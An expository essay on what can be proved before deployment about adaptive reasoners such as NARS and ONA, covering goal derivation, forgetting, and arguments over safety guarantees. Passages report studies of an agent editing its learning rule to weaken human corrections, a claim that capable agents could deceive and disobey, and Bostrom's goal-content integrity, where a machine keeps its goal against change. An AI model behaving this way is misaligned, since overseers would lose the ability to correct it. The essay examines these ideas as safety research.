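# Adaptive reasoners whose behaviour depends on their history: what can be guaranteed before deployment

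## Reasoners that learn with too little knowledge and computing time

An adaptive reasoner is a computer program that draws conclusions from a store of beliefs and revises that store for as long as it runs. Its behaviour depends on its code and on everything it has taken in so far, so two copies that start out identical can end up acting differently. Before deploying software, engineers prove things about the code, or they test the program and expect it to keep behaving as it did in the tests. It is not obvious what either method can guarantee about a program that continues to learn after the tests.

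Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked since the 1990s on one such program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He holds that experience largely determines what such a system does, so design alone cannot make it safe. Other researchers think a designer can fix the decisive factors in advance, above all the goals. Still others would guarantee only what remains true whatever the system experiences. NARS is a good test case for all three views because its built-in part is easy to separate from what it acquires, which is seldom true of a person or an animal.

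### The working conditions

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem when it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it can meet that procedure's computing demands. The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR) is that a system normally cannot count on having either. Wang divides this assumption into three requirements.

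The system must be finite, meaning that its speed and storage stay roughly constant and it has to manage them itself. All computers are finite, but most need someone else to decide what to do when resources run out. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a full disk, where the user decides what to delete.

A system under AIKR must also work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even when the system is busy, and a solution loses value the later it comes. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer after two seconds and no better answer after seven. A system under AIKR should produce an answer early and improve it as time allows.

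Finally, the system must be open, meaning that it accepts input with any content, though it can restrict the form, as every system does. New information may contradict its existing knowledge, and a new task may require something it has not learned to do.

The definition also requires the system to learn from experience. A system that lacked knowledge and didn't try to learn would in practice be treating its knowledge as sufficient. Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to adjust to past experience, whether or not it succeeds. The adjustment helps only if the future resembles the past in the relevant respects. If it doesn't, the adjustment may make things worse, but it still counts as adaptation. Calling a system adaptive therefore gives no guarantee of how well it will perform.

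Not everyone accepts AIKR as part of the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, called the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" because, they argued, a vastly more powerful machine would not be less intelligent for having resources to spare. *A General Theory of Intelligence* replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not converge on an unlimited one as its resources grow. Systems that work under these conditions exist, and what can be guaranteed about them does not depend on whether they count as intelligent.

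### Beliefs, questions and goals

NARS represents all its inputs and conclusions as sentences in a formal language called Narsese. The simplest statements link two terms. For example, "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes three types of sentence. A judgment is a statement with a truth-value, and the system's stored judgments are its beliefs. A question is a request for a truth-value, or for a term that fills a gap ("robin → ?"). A goal is a statement that the system is to make true by carrying out operations, which are actions it can execute directly, such as opening a door.

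The truth-value is a pair of numbers, frequency and confidence. Let w be the total amount of evidence for a statement and w⁺ the positive part of it. Then

f = w⁺ / w  and  c = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant, normally 1. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives the case of a system that has observed four crows, three of them black. The statement that crows are black gets frequency 3/4 = 0.75 and confidence 4/5 = 0.80, as would any other statement that had passed three tests out of four.

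Frequency alone does not show how easily new evidence could change a result. One black crow and ten thousand black crows both give a frequency of 1, but the first result is much easier to change. Confidence reflects this difference, since it is 0.5 after one crow and about 0.9999 after ten thousand. It also indicates how far the next observation can move the frequency. If three of four crows are black, a fifth crow moves the frequency to 0.8 if it is black and to 0.6 if it is not, and a single observation cannot move it outside that range.

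When two separate bodies of evidence bear on the same statement, NARS pools them. If nine of ten crows are black in one body of evidence and three of four in the other, the pooled evidence has twelve black crows out of fourteen, so the revised truth-value is (6/7, 14/15). These numbers need not come from real counting; they mean that the statement has as much support as if that many ideal tests had given those results. If a user enters a judgment without a truth-value, NARS assigns the default (1, 0.9), which Wang's formula equates with nine favourable observations and none against.

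Confidence in anything learned from experience can approach 1 but never reach it. Every such belief therefore stays open to revision, however old or well supported, which is why the set of inference rules that NARS uses is called Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for such agents, also describes NAL as treating every piece of knowledge as tentative and every inference as revisable.

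Goals carry a similar pair of numbers, the desire-value. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, restates the definition: the desire-value of an event is the truth-value of the claim that the event leads to the state the system's current goals add up to. From this comes the usual way of deriving new goals. If A leads to C, and C is a goal, then A becomes a goal too. (How the rules should treat things to be avoided is less settled, and Xu proposes a separate kind of sentence for them.)

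In a small run, Wang and colleagues told the system that Michael sold a car, then that Michael got rich, and then gave it the goal of being rich. The system generalized from this single case to the rule that whoever sells a car gets rich, with frequency 1.00 and confidence 0.31. It then used the rule to derive a goal that nobody had entered, selling a car, with confidence 0.28. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating sequence as a sign of causation often leads to mistakes, and they rely on later negative evidence to correct them.

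### Priority, forgetting and the working cycle

A stock of revisable sentences soon allows more inferences than any machine can carry out. Under AIKR, NARS cannot count on getting more computing power, so it has to choose which inferences to make. It groups sentences into concepts, one for each term, so that everything about robins can be reached from the concept "robin". A sentence awaiting processing is called a task, and it can be a new judgment to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. Each concept, belief and task has a priority, a number that determines how likely it is to be processed next. Priority reflects an item's quality, its past usefulness and its relevance to the present context.

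The items are stored in bags, which are containers with a fixed capacity. The system picks items from a bag at random, favouring those with high priority. When a new item arrives at a full bag, the system removes the item with the lowest priority. Forgetting in NARS means either that an item's priority falls, so the system picks it less often, or that the system removes the item altogether.

The program consists of one short routine, repeated for as long as it runs. *Memory and Control*, an outline of this part of NARS, gives the working cycle in six steps:

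1. Select a concept from memory.
2. Select a task from that concept.
3. Select a belief from the same concept.
4. Apply the inference rules that fit this task and this belief, and so derive new tasks.
5. Put the used items back with adjusted priorities.
6. File the derived tasks and any new input under their concepts, and report an answer to a user's question if it is the best found so far.

Each bag operation takes a small constant time, which matters for bounding how long a cycle lasts. Any solution to a problem emerges from many cycles rather than from a dedicated step in the cycle. These cycles are interleaved with cycles spent on other tasks, in an order that depends on the priorities at the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the handling of a particular task usually cannot be predicted or accurately repeated. *A General Theory of Intelligence* states that although nobody can specify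 a complete learning process in advance, a designer can specify every valid type of step and how the steps combine.

NARS is a research system with several implementations. Wang and colleagues ran the car example on OpenNARS. Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse described a later version, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), in 2020. It is designed for efficient control and real-time use. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses ONA as the engine for a reasoning benchmark, and keeps a problem only if ONA produces the expected answer when it runs the translated version. *Memory and Control* describes the control part of NARS as less developed than the logic, with details that still need testing and tuning.

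### Memory as a function of experience

Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, equates a system's experience with the history of its interaction with the environment. The formulation that everything else turns on is in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where Wang writes that the design of NARS "maps the system's experience (its nurture) into the state of its memory". In symbols:

M = D(h)

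Here h is the history, the ordered sequence of all inputs the system has received. D is the design, and M is the resulting state of memory. The system's next action depends on M and the present input.

Timing is part of h. Wang and colleagues write experience as a stream of sentences with the interval after each one, and a long pause gives the system more cycles for reasoning. The same h can still leave different memories if the random draws from the bags differ. The simplest treatment is to make the source of random numbers a fixed part of D. A claim about D that is meant to hold regardless of luck must then also hold for every sequence of draws.

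The following table sets out what *A General Theory of Intelligence* places on each side, with original goals added.

| Part of the design | What it settles | What history supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language (Narsese) | Which beliefs, questions and goals are possible | The ones that actually occur, and the concepts that grow around them |
| Inference rules | What follows from a given pair of sentences, and with what truth-value | The sentences that serve as premises |
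| Memory and control | How each cycle picks a concept, a task and a belief | The priorities that tilt the choice |
| Operations | The basic actions available | Knowledge of when an action works and what it leads to |
| Original goals | What the system pursues at the start | Further goals from users, and goals derived along the way |

Learning in NARS changes only the contents of the right-hand column. It adds, revises and removes sentences and shifts their priorities, but leaves the rules alone. According to Wang and colleagues, the system cannot modify the code of its control routine either. It can influence its own thinking within limits, through "mental operations" that lower the confidence of a belief or draw attention to a concept, but those operations are part of the design.

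The last two rows are less clear-cut than the first three. NARS can accept new operations while it runs, and Wang and colleagues allow either a user or the system itself to connect them. The list of possible actions is therefore fixed only if whoever deploys the system prevents this. In Wang's basic description, memory starts out empty, and goals arrive as input like everything else. A designer can load some goals beforehand, or copy in a snapshot (a saved copy of another system's memory at one moment). *A General Theory of Intelligence* treats such shortcuts as equivalent in effect to some experience the system could have had. Counting preloaded goals as part of the design is thus a convention and does not give them a protected place in memory.

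*Rigid Flexibility* (Wang, 2004) contrasts adaptive systems with instinctive ones, whose behaviour does not vary with experience. An instinctive system's behaviour does not depend on h, so a test passed today is good evidence about next year. A test of an adaptive system examines D(h) only for the history h that the system has had so far. By next year that history will be longer, so the system may behave differently.

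### Guarantees and the histories they cover

A design-time guarantee is a claim about the running system, proved before deployment, that holds for every history h in a stated set H. It has the form "for every h in H, D(h) has P", where P is the guaranteed property. If the claim concerns the system's behaviour, P must also cover whatever input comes next. Leaving H unstated can easily make a guarantee sound stronger than it is.

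We can guarantee some properties without knowing anything about the system's future, because they hold even when H includes every possible history. A bag, for example, starts empty and loses an item whenever it gains one while full, so it never exceeds its capacity.

By contrast, the claim that NARS will never adopt the goal of selling a car fails over the set of all histories, because three sentences about Michael and money are enough to refute it. It might hold over a narrower set, such as histories in which nobody ever mentions selling cars. The people running the deployed system would then have to keep its experience inside that set, since the proof would not ensure this. Some claims seem impossible to prove for any H, such as that the system's next prediction will come true. That depends on the world as well as on D(h), and Wang denies that any amount of past support can guarantee it.

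We can guarantee the capacity of a bag before deployment, whatever the system's history, but we can't guarantee that a prediction will be true. Most of what people want to know about a system before they deploy it falls between these two cases, so we have to work out which claims can be made for all histories, which for some, and which for none.

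## The case that experience decides what such a system does

Wang's argument begins with how computers usually solve problems. A programmer works out a method for a whole class of inputs, and the computer applies it to each one. Quicksort, for instance, sorts any list of comparable items. Wang (2009), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, calls this algorithmic problem solving. This approach makes ordinary software predictable, because the output depends only on the method and the input. Wang points out in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* that the computer also resets its working environment after each problem, so the same input produces the same result next time.

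A system under AIKR often has no such method. An algorithm for the problem may not exist, or nobody may have found one, or the system may not know it or have time to run it. Researchers usually look for an algorithm that solves an easier version of the problem. Wang proposes instead that the system work directly on the individual problem with whatever knowledge and time it has at that moment, which he calls case-by-case problem solving.

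### Fixed steps in an unplanned order

Each step in NARS follows an algorithm that programmers wrote, but which beliefs the system uses to answer a question, and in what order, depends on the contents of its memory and on priorities that change constantly. The sequence of steps is therefore determined while the system is running, and the system may treat the same question differently the second time.

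Suppose a user asks NARS whether whales are fish, just after a conversation about things that swim in the sea. Beliefs about swimming have a high priority at that moment, so the system probably uses them first, and it may answer with low confidence that whales are fish. A week later, the user asks again after a conversation about animals that nurse their young. The system now reaches other beliefs first and answers that whales are not fish, even though neither its code nor the question has changed.

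The first attempt may also have influenced the second, since NARS keeps its intermediate conclusions in the same memory as everything else. Wang contrasts this with traditional rule-based systems, which clear their working memory after solving a problem. Those systems still compute a fixed function from problems to answers, even if no programmer wrote it out.

Wang allows that NARS could be said to follow a different algorithm on each occasion, but thinks this usage makes the word "algorithm" useless. An observer could record such an algorithm only after the system had finished, and could not use it to predict how the system would handle the next occurrence of the same task.

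A better objection is that computer scientists already know how to analyse programs that give varying answers. A randomized algorithm makes some of its choices by chance. An anytime algorithm gives a rough answer early and a better one if it has longer to run. In both cases we can treat the varying factor (the random number or the running time) as an extra input, which makes the program an ordinary function again. If we run a randomized algorithm many times on one problem, its answers form a probability distribution that we can measure. An anytime algorithm should return the same result each time we run it on the same problem for the same amount of time.

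Wang denies that NARS reduces to a randomized or anytime algorithm. Both kinds of algorithm select from a family of procedures that exists beforehand, and NARS has no such family. Repeated answers from NARS need not form a distribution, because each attempt changes the memory that the next one starts from. Giving it the same amount of time twice doesn't ensure the same answer either.

The reduction does work, though, if the additional input is the whole of memory plus everything that arrives while the system is solving the problem. Wang concedes that the solutions and the computing resources they require are practically unpredictable "unless the system's experience in the past and near future" is fully known and someone can simulate the system step by step in full detail. In a footnote to *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (2011), he likewise accepts that NARS, taken over its whole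 life, is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

Wang argues that to predict what NARS will do, its designer would need the system's entire future experience, which doesn't exist yet when the system is deployed. The designer of a randomized algorithm, by contrast, knows in advance which random numbers can occur and how often. Wang doesn't claim that NARS goes beyond computation or that its behaviour has no cause. With good enough logs, an investigator could replay a run afterwards and find out why the system acted as it did, but a guarantee is needed before deployment.

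The 2011 paper states the same point in symbols. S is a stretch of the system's input, which Wang calls a stimulus, and R is the stretch of actions that responds to it. In ordinary software, R = F(S) wherever S occurs in the system's experience. In NARS, the same S can lead to a different R later. Wang says this happens even though "there is no pure-random factor" in the system's behaviour. This is slightly at odds with the random draws from bags, but he seems to mean that evidence justifies every conclusion the system reaches. ONA is a clearer example because it takes the highest-priority items from a ranked queue instead of drawing them at random. Two small calculations with ONA's formulas show how identical copies come to differ without any randomness inside the machine.

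### Different evidence

ONA stores what it knows about an action as a link of the form (a, op) ⇒ g, which means that in situation a, performing operation op leads to g. When g is a goal and a has just occurred, ONA works out how strongly the link recommends op. Hammer and Lofthouse, in *OpenNARS for Applications*, reduce a truth-value to a single number for this purpose, the expectation:

exp = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

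ONA compares the links that lead to the goal and executes the operation with the highest expectation if that expectation exceeds a decision threshold. Otherwise, it turns the preconditions of those links into subgoals and works on them.

Take two identical reasoners that each test the same action four times. For the first reasoner the action succeeds three times, and for the second it succeeds once. Both have the same amount of evidence, so both have a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. Their frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives

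first reasoner: 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.70

second reasoner: 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.30.

With an illustrative threshold of 0.5, the first reasoner performs the action and the second does not. (The calculation takes the situation and the goal as certain. It also leaves out a provisional failure that ONA records whenever it makes a prediction, and which a success then outweighs.)

Substituting the definitions of f and c simplifies the expectation to (w⁺ + 1/2)/(w + 1). This equals 0.5 when there is no evidence and exceeds 0.5 only when successes outnumber failures. Suppose identical reasoners in identical worlds each test an action four times, and the action works with probability 0.5. Each reasoner has a 5 in 16 chance of seeing at least three successes, so in about 43 per cent of pairs one reasoner will act and the other will not. Both are working correctly, since each has drawn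 the conclusion that its own evidence supports.

Differences of this kind can shrink. If an action works 70 per cent of the time and both reasoners test it a hundred times, both will almost certainly end up performing it. But a reasoner that stops performing an action also stops collecting evidence about it. ONA tries operations at random while it has no knowledge of what they do, and it stops these trials for an operation in a given situation once it has a sufficiently confident link. If a confidence of 0.8 is enough to end the trials, the second reasoner may never correct for its four unlucky tests, because it would need three more successes in a row to get above the threshold for acting and it is no longer trying the action.

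### The same inputs in a different order

The second calculation concerns what the system forgets. ONA's memory holds a fixed number of concepts, and when a new one arrives at a full memory, ONA removes the least useful one. It computes usefulness from how often the system has used a concept and how recently:

raw usefulness = use count / (recency + 1)

Recency is the time since the concept was last used. ONA then divides the result by itself plus one to scale it between 0 and 1.

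A hypothetical system has a memory with room for two concepts. One input arrives at each time step, and the system uses each concept only once, on arrival. One copy receives A, B, then C, while another receives B, A, then C.

| Order of inputs | Usefulness of A when C arrives | Usefulness of B when C arrives | Concept removed | Concepts left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.25 | 0.33 | A | B and C |
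| B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.25 | B | A and C |

The two copies run the same code and have received the same three inputs, but only one can now answer a question about A. If the concept of A contained a warning, the other copy has lost that warning.

Real memories are much larger, and frequent use protects a concept to some extent. If the system had used A three times before B arrived, it would have removed B in the first case as well. But this protection fades with disuse. A concept used a hundred times and then not used for 1,000 steps has a raw usefulness of 100/1,001, or about 0.10. A concept used once, eight steps ago, has a raw usefulness of 1/9, or about 0.11, so ONA would remove the well-used concept first. Knowledge about rare dangers is particularly vulnerable to removal because the system goes for long periods without needing it.

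The order of the inputs matters here only because memory is full. With room for three concepts, neither copy would have removed anything. When NARS pools two bodies of evidence for the same timeless statement, it adds them up, so the truth-value is the same whichever arrived first.

Order can also matter for a reason that doesn't depend on capacity. When ONA observes A followed by B, it forms a link that A predicts B. A copy that observes B followed by A forms the opposite link. More memory would not remove this difference, because the order of events is part of the evidence for a system that learns to predict them. *Case-by-case* treatment also occurs outside NARS. *PATH-Bench* (2026), which tests current agents that accumulate experience, found that recent experience affected their performance more than their cumulative history did.

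### Competition for time

Two copies can receive the same evidence about a question, in the same order, and answer differently because one of them was busier. NARS divides its processing time among tasks in proportion to their priorities. In Wang's example in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, a task with priority 0.4 gets all of the system's time if it is alone, but only a third if a second task with priority 0.8 is present. Over thirty inference steps, a copy with only the first task spends all thirty on it, while a copy with both tasks spends about ten. The busier copy may therefore never reach a belief that would have changed its answer.

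Priorities also decay at different rates. Wang gives each task a durability d between 0 and 1, and a task's expected total share of processing is proportional to −u₀/ln d, where u₀ is its initial priority. This value is 1.15 for a task with priority 0.8 and durability 0.5, and 1.79 for one with priority 0.4 and durability 0.8. The second task starts with half the priority but gets over 50 per cent more processing time because its priority decays more slowly. Meanwhile, the system keeps revising both priority and durability in light of its results.

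Because the pool of tasks has a fixed capacity, the system can drop a question before finding any answer to it. A subquestion that the system raised while answering a user's question may also stay active after the original question has gone. Wang thinks this is worthwhile, because the answer might help with similar questions later. But a system that has been running for a while therefore spends some of its time on matters only remotely related to anything a user asked, and these compete with whatever the next user asks.

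A designer can reduce each of these sources of divergence, but in different ways. More testing narrows the gap between reasoners that saw different samples of the same world. Extra memory and speed reduce the effects of competition, although under AIKR the system can't count on having enough of either. To remove all the differences at once, the designer would have to give every copy the same inputs at the same moments, and the same random numbers if the implementation uses them. That is possible in a laboratory, but hardly for copies that work for different people.

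### The argument that no proof can establish safety

These mechanisms show that experience affects what NARS does. *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) goes much further and argues that nobody can ever guarantee that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be safe, because its behaviour is "not fully determined by its design and initial state". The paper was responding to proposals to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could provide such a guarantee.

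1. The system is bounded. It lacks some of the knowledge, computing power and time that its problems call for, so it will sometimes make mistakes.
2. It will act in an environment that its designers do not fully know and cannot predict.
3. It adapts, so its response to a new situation depends mostly on how experience has shaped its knowledge and motivations.
4. Whether the system is safe is one of the things that vary with its experience.
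5. Nobody can know or control all of that experience in advance.
6. A proof given before deployment can rely only on what is known before deployment, which is the design and the initial state.
7. Therefore no such proof can establish that the system will be safe.

Bieger and colleagues state the first three premises explicitly. They express the fourth by comparing such a system to a person, saying that whether it becomes a "good citizen" will depend largely on its upbringing. The fifth appears in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange of letters between Wang and Luke Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Wang wrote that fully controlling a system's experience is practically impossible. The sixth is implicit in the 2015 paper's notion of a guarantee.

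The first two premises apply to fixed programs as well as adaptive systems. A fixed program can also do damage in an environment its programmers failed to foresee, yet engineers still prove useful things about fixed programs. Wang similarly says in the dialogue that a system under AIKR can cause harm in a novel situation because it doesn't know enough, even if its goals are good. This is a fair reason to doubt any promise that a system will never cause harm, but it applies equally to a system that learns nothing after deployment.

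Premise 3 brings in adaptation, but it doesn't get us to the conclusion either. The two reasoners that tested an action four times behave differently, and yet neither can exceed its memory capacity or become completely certain of anything it has learned. Two histories can produce different memories that have the same property P. To rule out a guarantee of P, one has to show that some history produces a memory without it. Premise 4 asserts that this is true of the properties that matter for safety, and it therefore carries most of the weight. (It is also where the opposing reply begins, that some properties worth having do hold under every history.)

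The comparison with children gives premise 4 only modest support. Parents can't choose a child's cognitive architecture, whereas the designer of NARS can choose its rules and its list of operations. ONA's own formula provides a better argument. Suppose the decision threshold is θ, and an action has succeeded n times without failing. Its expectation is (n + 1/2)/(n + 1), which exceeds θ as soon as

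n > (θ − 1/2) / (1 − θ).

A cautious designer might set the threshold at 0.9, which takes five successes in a row, or at 0.99, which takes fifty. A user can also tell the system that the action works. With the default truth-value of (1, 0.9), that one sentence produces an expectation of 0.95, which exceeds the 0.9 threshold.

For any operation that ONA selects in this way, and any threshold below 1, there is a history after which it will perform the operation when the right situation and goal come up. There is also a history after which it won't, because enough failures will bring the expectation down again. This second possibility matters as much as the first if the operation is something like closing a valve in an emergency. The learning mechanism therefore can't guarantee that the system will never open the valve, or that it will always close it. Any guarantee would have to come from elsewhere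 in the design, for example from leaving the operation out or adding a block that learning can't remove.

This supports premise 4 for any claim about when a system will use the operations it has, but it leaves open how likely the bad histories are. A single possible counterexample defeats a guarantee over all histories, but it might require fifty coincidences in a row, and a designer could reasonably accept that risk. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Bieger and colleagues draw. If experience alone determines when the system uses its available operations, the argument rules out a proof that it will use them safely in every history. Whether it rules out more depends on how much of the system's safety is determined by when it uses those operations.

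### What it would cost to remove the dependence

Wang accepts in the dialogue with Muehlhauser that the argument wouldn't apply if a designer stopped the system from adapting. If the designer fixed the goals, the knowledge, the resources and everything else that influences behaviour, "then we may get guaranteed safety", but the system would be like today's ordinary computer and wouldn't count as intelligent. The goals need fixing too because, in his view, they also change with experience, which Muehlhauser disputed. He adds that questions about a system's safety are empirical. Designers can prove theorems in logic and probability theory, but they can at most have strong evidence for a claim about how the system will fare in the world.

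The claim about intelligence follows from Wang's definition, and someone who only wants a safe and useful machine needn't care about it. Wang prefers an ordinary algorithm to the case-by-case approach wherever people have the knowledge to write one and the resources to run it, and Wang (2013), in *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program*, describes a general system as able to work either way. On this view, a hospital that needs a drug-dose calculator should buy a conventional program. The dilemma arises for jobs that nobody knows how to specify in advance.

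For those jobs, freezing the system brings its own risks. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) acknowledges that developers can test a fixed system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. But it argues that fixed systems aren't safer, because the world changes around them and they then either get worse in unsafe ways or need people to step in. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the system hasn't changed. This is a good reason to doubt that freezing solves the problem. But an operator who lets the system learn, so that experience can correct it, still gives up some of the assurance that the tests provided.

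It is also unclear what the impossibility argument implies for research policy. Bieger and colleagues use it against the proposal to wait for a proof of safety, since the wait would never end. They think researchers should build early systems, which would be weak and ignorant at first, and study them carefully. A reader commenting on the Muehlhauser dialogue accepted Wang's comparison with raising children but concluded that such systems shouldn't be built at all, given how often children turn out badly. The argument alone can't settle whether to proceed without proof, because that decision requires an estimate of how large the risk is.

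### Recent versions of the argument

In *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, draws on biology to reach a similar position. Minai argues that an AGI would resemble an animal more than a manufactured product. Buyers know what to expect from aircraft and computers because of their factory settings and test results. They would have no such assurance about an agent that keeps adapting and interacting with people and other agents, and Minai suggests that any "factory settings" for good behaviour could fade through dilution or by the agent's own choice.

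Minai also makes an argument that doesn't depend on history. To be useful in unfamiliar situations, an agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to revise its plans, and he argues that these same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. He concludes that the most we can achieve is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect roughly the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Bounded alignment isn't a guarantee in the sense used here, because it doesn't specify a set of histories or define "almost always". Minai expects that even bounded alignment could fail as the agent or its surroundings change. His paper contains no experiment, so the strength of his argument depends on how far one accepts the comparison with animals. He allows that unchangeable built-in features could limit or expose bad behaviour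 before it becomes dangerous, which suggests that he doesn't think experience decides everything.

Charles Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) extend the idea to agents that can rewrite their own learning methods. (Charles Wang, of Columbia University, is not the designer of NARS.) In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that current safety methods mostly certify an agent's behaviour at one moment, while long-run safety depends on the learner that will produce its later behaviour. They describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and that gradually edits its learning rule to give the corrections less weight. It continues to do its job well and may still pass familiar tests, but the same correction has less and less effect.

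They propose aiming for "teachability", meaning that an agent can still take in corrections after any sequence of permitted changes to itself. This has the same form as a design-time guarantee, with permitted changes in place of histories. Like the Reykjavik group, they distrust judging a learner by its present conduct, but they respond by looking for a property that should survive learning. They support the proposal with theory and a small synthetic study, and don't claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

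NARS can't rewrite its inference rules, so it can't lose teachability in quite this way. But its history affects how much correction it needs. At a threshold of 0.5, a reasoner that has seen an action succeed five times will stop performing it after five failures, whereas one that has seen a thousand successes will stop only after a thousand failures. Every NARS belief remains open to revision, but that may not help much when someone has to correct the second reasoner quickly.

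In one experiment in *Artificial Id* (2026), a change in the meaning of a sensor's signals made a previously useful behaviour harmful, and the agent recovered by continuing to learn. The experiment shows that adaptation changes behaviour and can be valuable, but it doesn't show an agent losing its alignment. The paper warns that in larger systems, experience after deployment could move behaviour away from what was aligned if every part of the system's drive remains free to adapt. It therefore recommends putting hard constraints in the architecture, outside the preferences that the system can revise. In NARS, these constraints would have to go into the code because preloaded goals have no protected place in memory.

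## The case that the designer can settle it: lasting goals and proofs

In his 2012 exchange with Wang, Muehlhauser granted that an adaptive system keeps changing the goals it adopts as means to something else. He also granted that nobody can predict its behaviour exactly, because that behaviour depends on its knowledge and resources. But he expected an advanced system to keep its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. A designer who knows those goals could then predict in outline what the system will do, however much it learns.

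Muehlhauser took the reason from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates it with a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If someone urges the machine to protect ecosystems instead, it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and so it keeps its old goal.

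Muehlhauser added that such predictions become more reliable as a system gains knowledge and resources. His example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to finish Super Mario Bros in half an hour. We can't foresee any of its moves, but we can be fairly sure it will succeed. If he is right, the designer can settle the most important fact about a system before it runs. Whether he is right about NARS depends on what happens to a goal once it enters the system's memory.

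### How NARS derives goals

In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes how NARS derives new goals from existing ones. Original goals enter the system as input, while derived goals are produced by the system itself. If A is a goal and the system selects a belief that B leads to A, it derives B as a possible goal.

Before pursuing B, NARS adds the new goal to its existing evidence about whether B is desirable, and so updates B's desire-value. Several goals can contribute evidence for or against B. NARS pursues B only if the expectation of this desire-value exceeds a threshold. It then checks whether B is already true. If not, it executes B if B is an operation, and otherwise it looks for beliefs about what leads to B and derives further goals from them.

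This procedure can settle conflicts sensibly. Suppose NARS is driving a car and has two goals, to keep moving and to avoid hitting pedestrians. When someone steps into the road, the second goal produces evidence for braking and against driving on. If that evidence is strong enough, the car brakes. In his lecture notes *Goal and Operation*, Wang treats conflicting and changing goals as a consequence of AIKR, and says this is why the system needs degrees of desire.

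After NARS derives goal B from goal A, it doesn't permanently keep the link between them. B competes for processing time like any other goal and can outlast A. In a conventional program, by contrast, a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it. Wang gives two reasons for the difference. A system with limited resources can't remember where every goal came from and check this each time it works on one. B may also be worth pursuing after A is gone, because it may serve other goals or A may come back.

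A goal that began as a means can become an end in itself, and achieving it may no longer help the original goal or may even prevent it. Wang calls this goal alienation. The psychologist Gordon Allport described something similar in people in 1937 and called it functional autonomy.

### A child goal that defeats its parent

Suppose NARS looks after a greenhouse, with the original goal of keeping the plants healthy. It starts work in winter and learns that plants stay healthy when the vents are closed. From this belief it derives the goal of having the vents closed. It does so several times over the winter, until nine pieces of evidence support the goal. The goal's desire-value is then (1, 0.9), with an expectation of 0.95.

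In June a gardener opens the vents. NARS's goal of having them closed is now unsatisfied and has a high desire-value, so NARS closes them. The greenhouse overheats and the plants die. Every step followed from a reasonable belief, but achieving the derived goal made the original one impossible.

If some of the plants survive, NARS can learn that closed vents are harmful in hot weather. That revises the belief, but it doesn't withdraw the goal, because the system no longer has a record that the goal rested on that belief. NARS has to return to the goal of healthy plants and combine it with the new belief, which produces evidence against closing the vents. If each such derivation counts as one piece of negative evidence, the expectation after n of them is

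9.5 / (10 + n),

which falls to 0.5 when n = 9. With a threshold of 0.5, NARS may keep closing the vents until then. (This leaves out the fading of old evidence about particular moments, which could shorten the process.)

The correction also requires the parent goal to still be active. If its priority has fallen, NARS will rarely select it, and if the system has removed it from a full bag, the correction may never happen. NARS could also forget about the vents before June, in which case no harm is done. Which of the two goals survives longer depends on what else the system has been doing.

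As a remedy, Wang considers letting the system derive only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones. He accepts that this is possible but objects that the system would no longer be intelligent, which is also his objection to fixing the goals. He also thinks goal alienation has good effects. People probably first made music as a means to something else, and many of the best scientists and athletes now enjoy their work for its own sake. He doesn't conclude that a system whose goals can become alienated must get out of control, since even an alienated goal came from an earlier goal and a belief, and people can influence both.

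### What would have to protect a final goal

The greenhouse example doesn't refute Bostrom, who limits his argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. Muehlhauser had made the same distinction. The disagreement is over whether the system contains final goals that are separate from the rest and keep their influence over it.

In NARS, by contrast, original and derived goals are the same sort of item in memory, with the same sort of desire-value and priority, and the system can forget either. Wang told Muehlhauser that the initial goals matter but that it is wrong to assume they will always dominate the system's decisions. An argument about what an agent would do to protect its final goals does not apply to a system that may stop considering those goals without deciding to drop them.

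NARS might come to protect a goal by reasoning. It might learn that it achieves goals more often when it keeps them in mind, and so derive the goal of keeping healthy plants in mind. But this would be another derived goal, so it would have to compete for time, and the system could forget it. Whether a particular system preserved its goals would then depend on what it had learned from experience, so a designer couldn't rely on it in advance.

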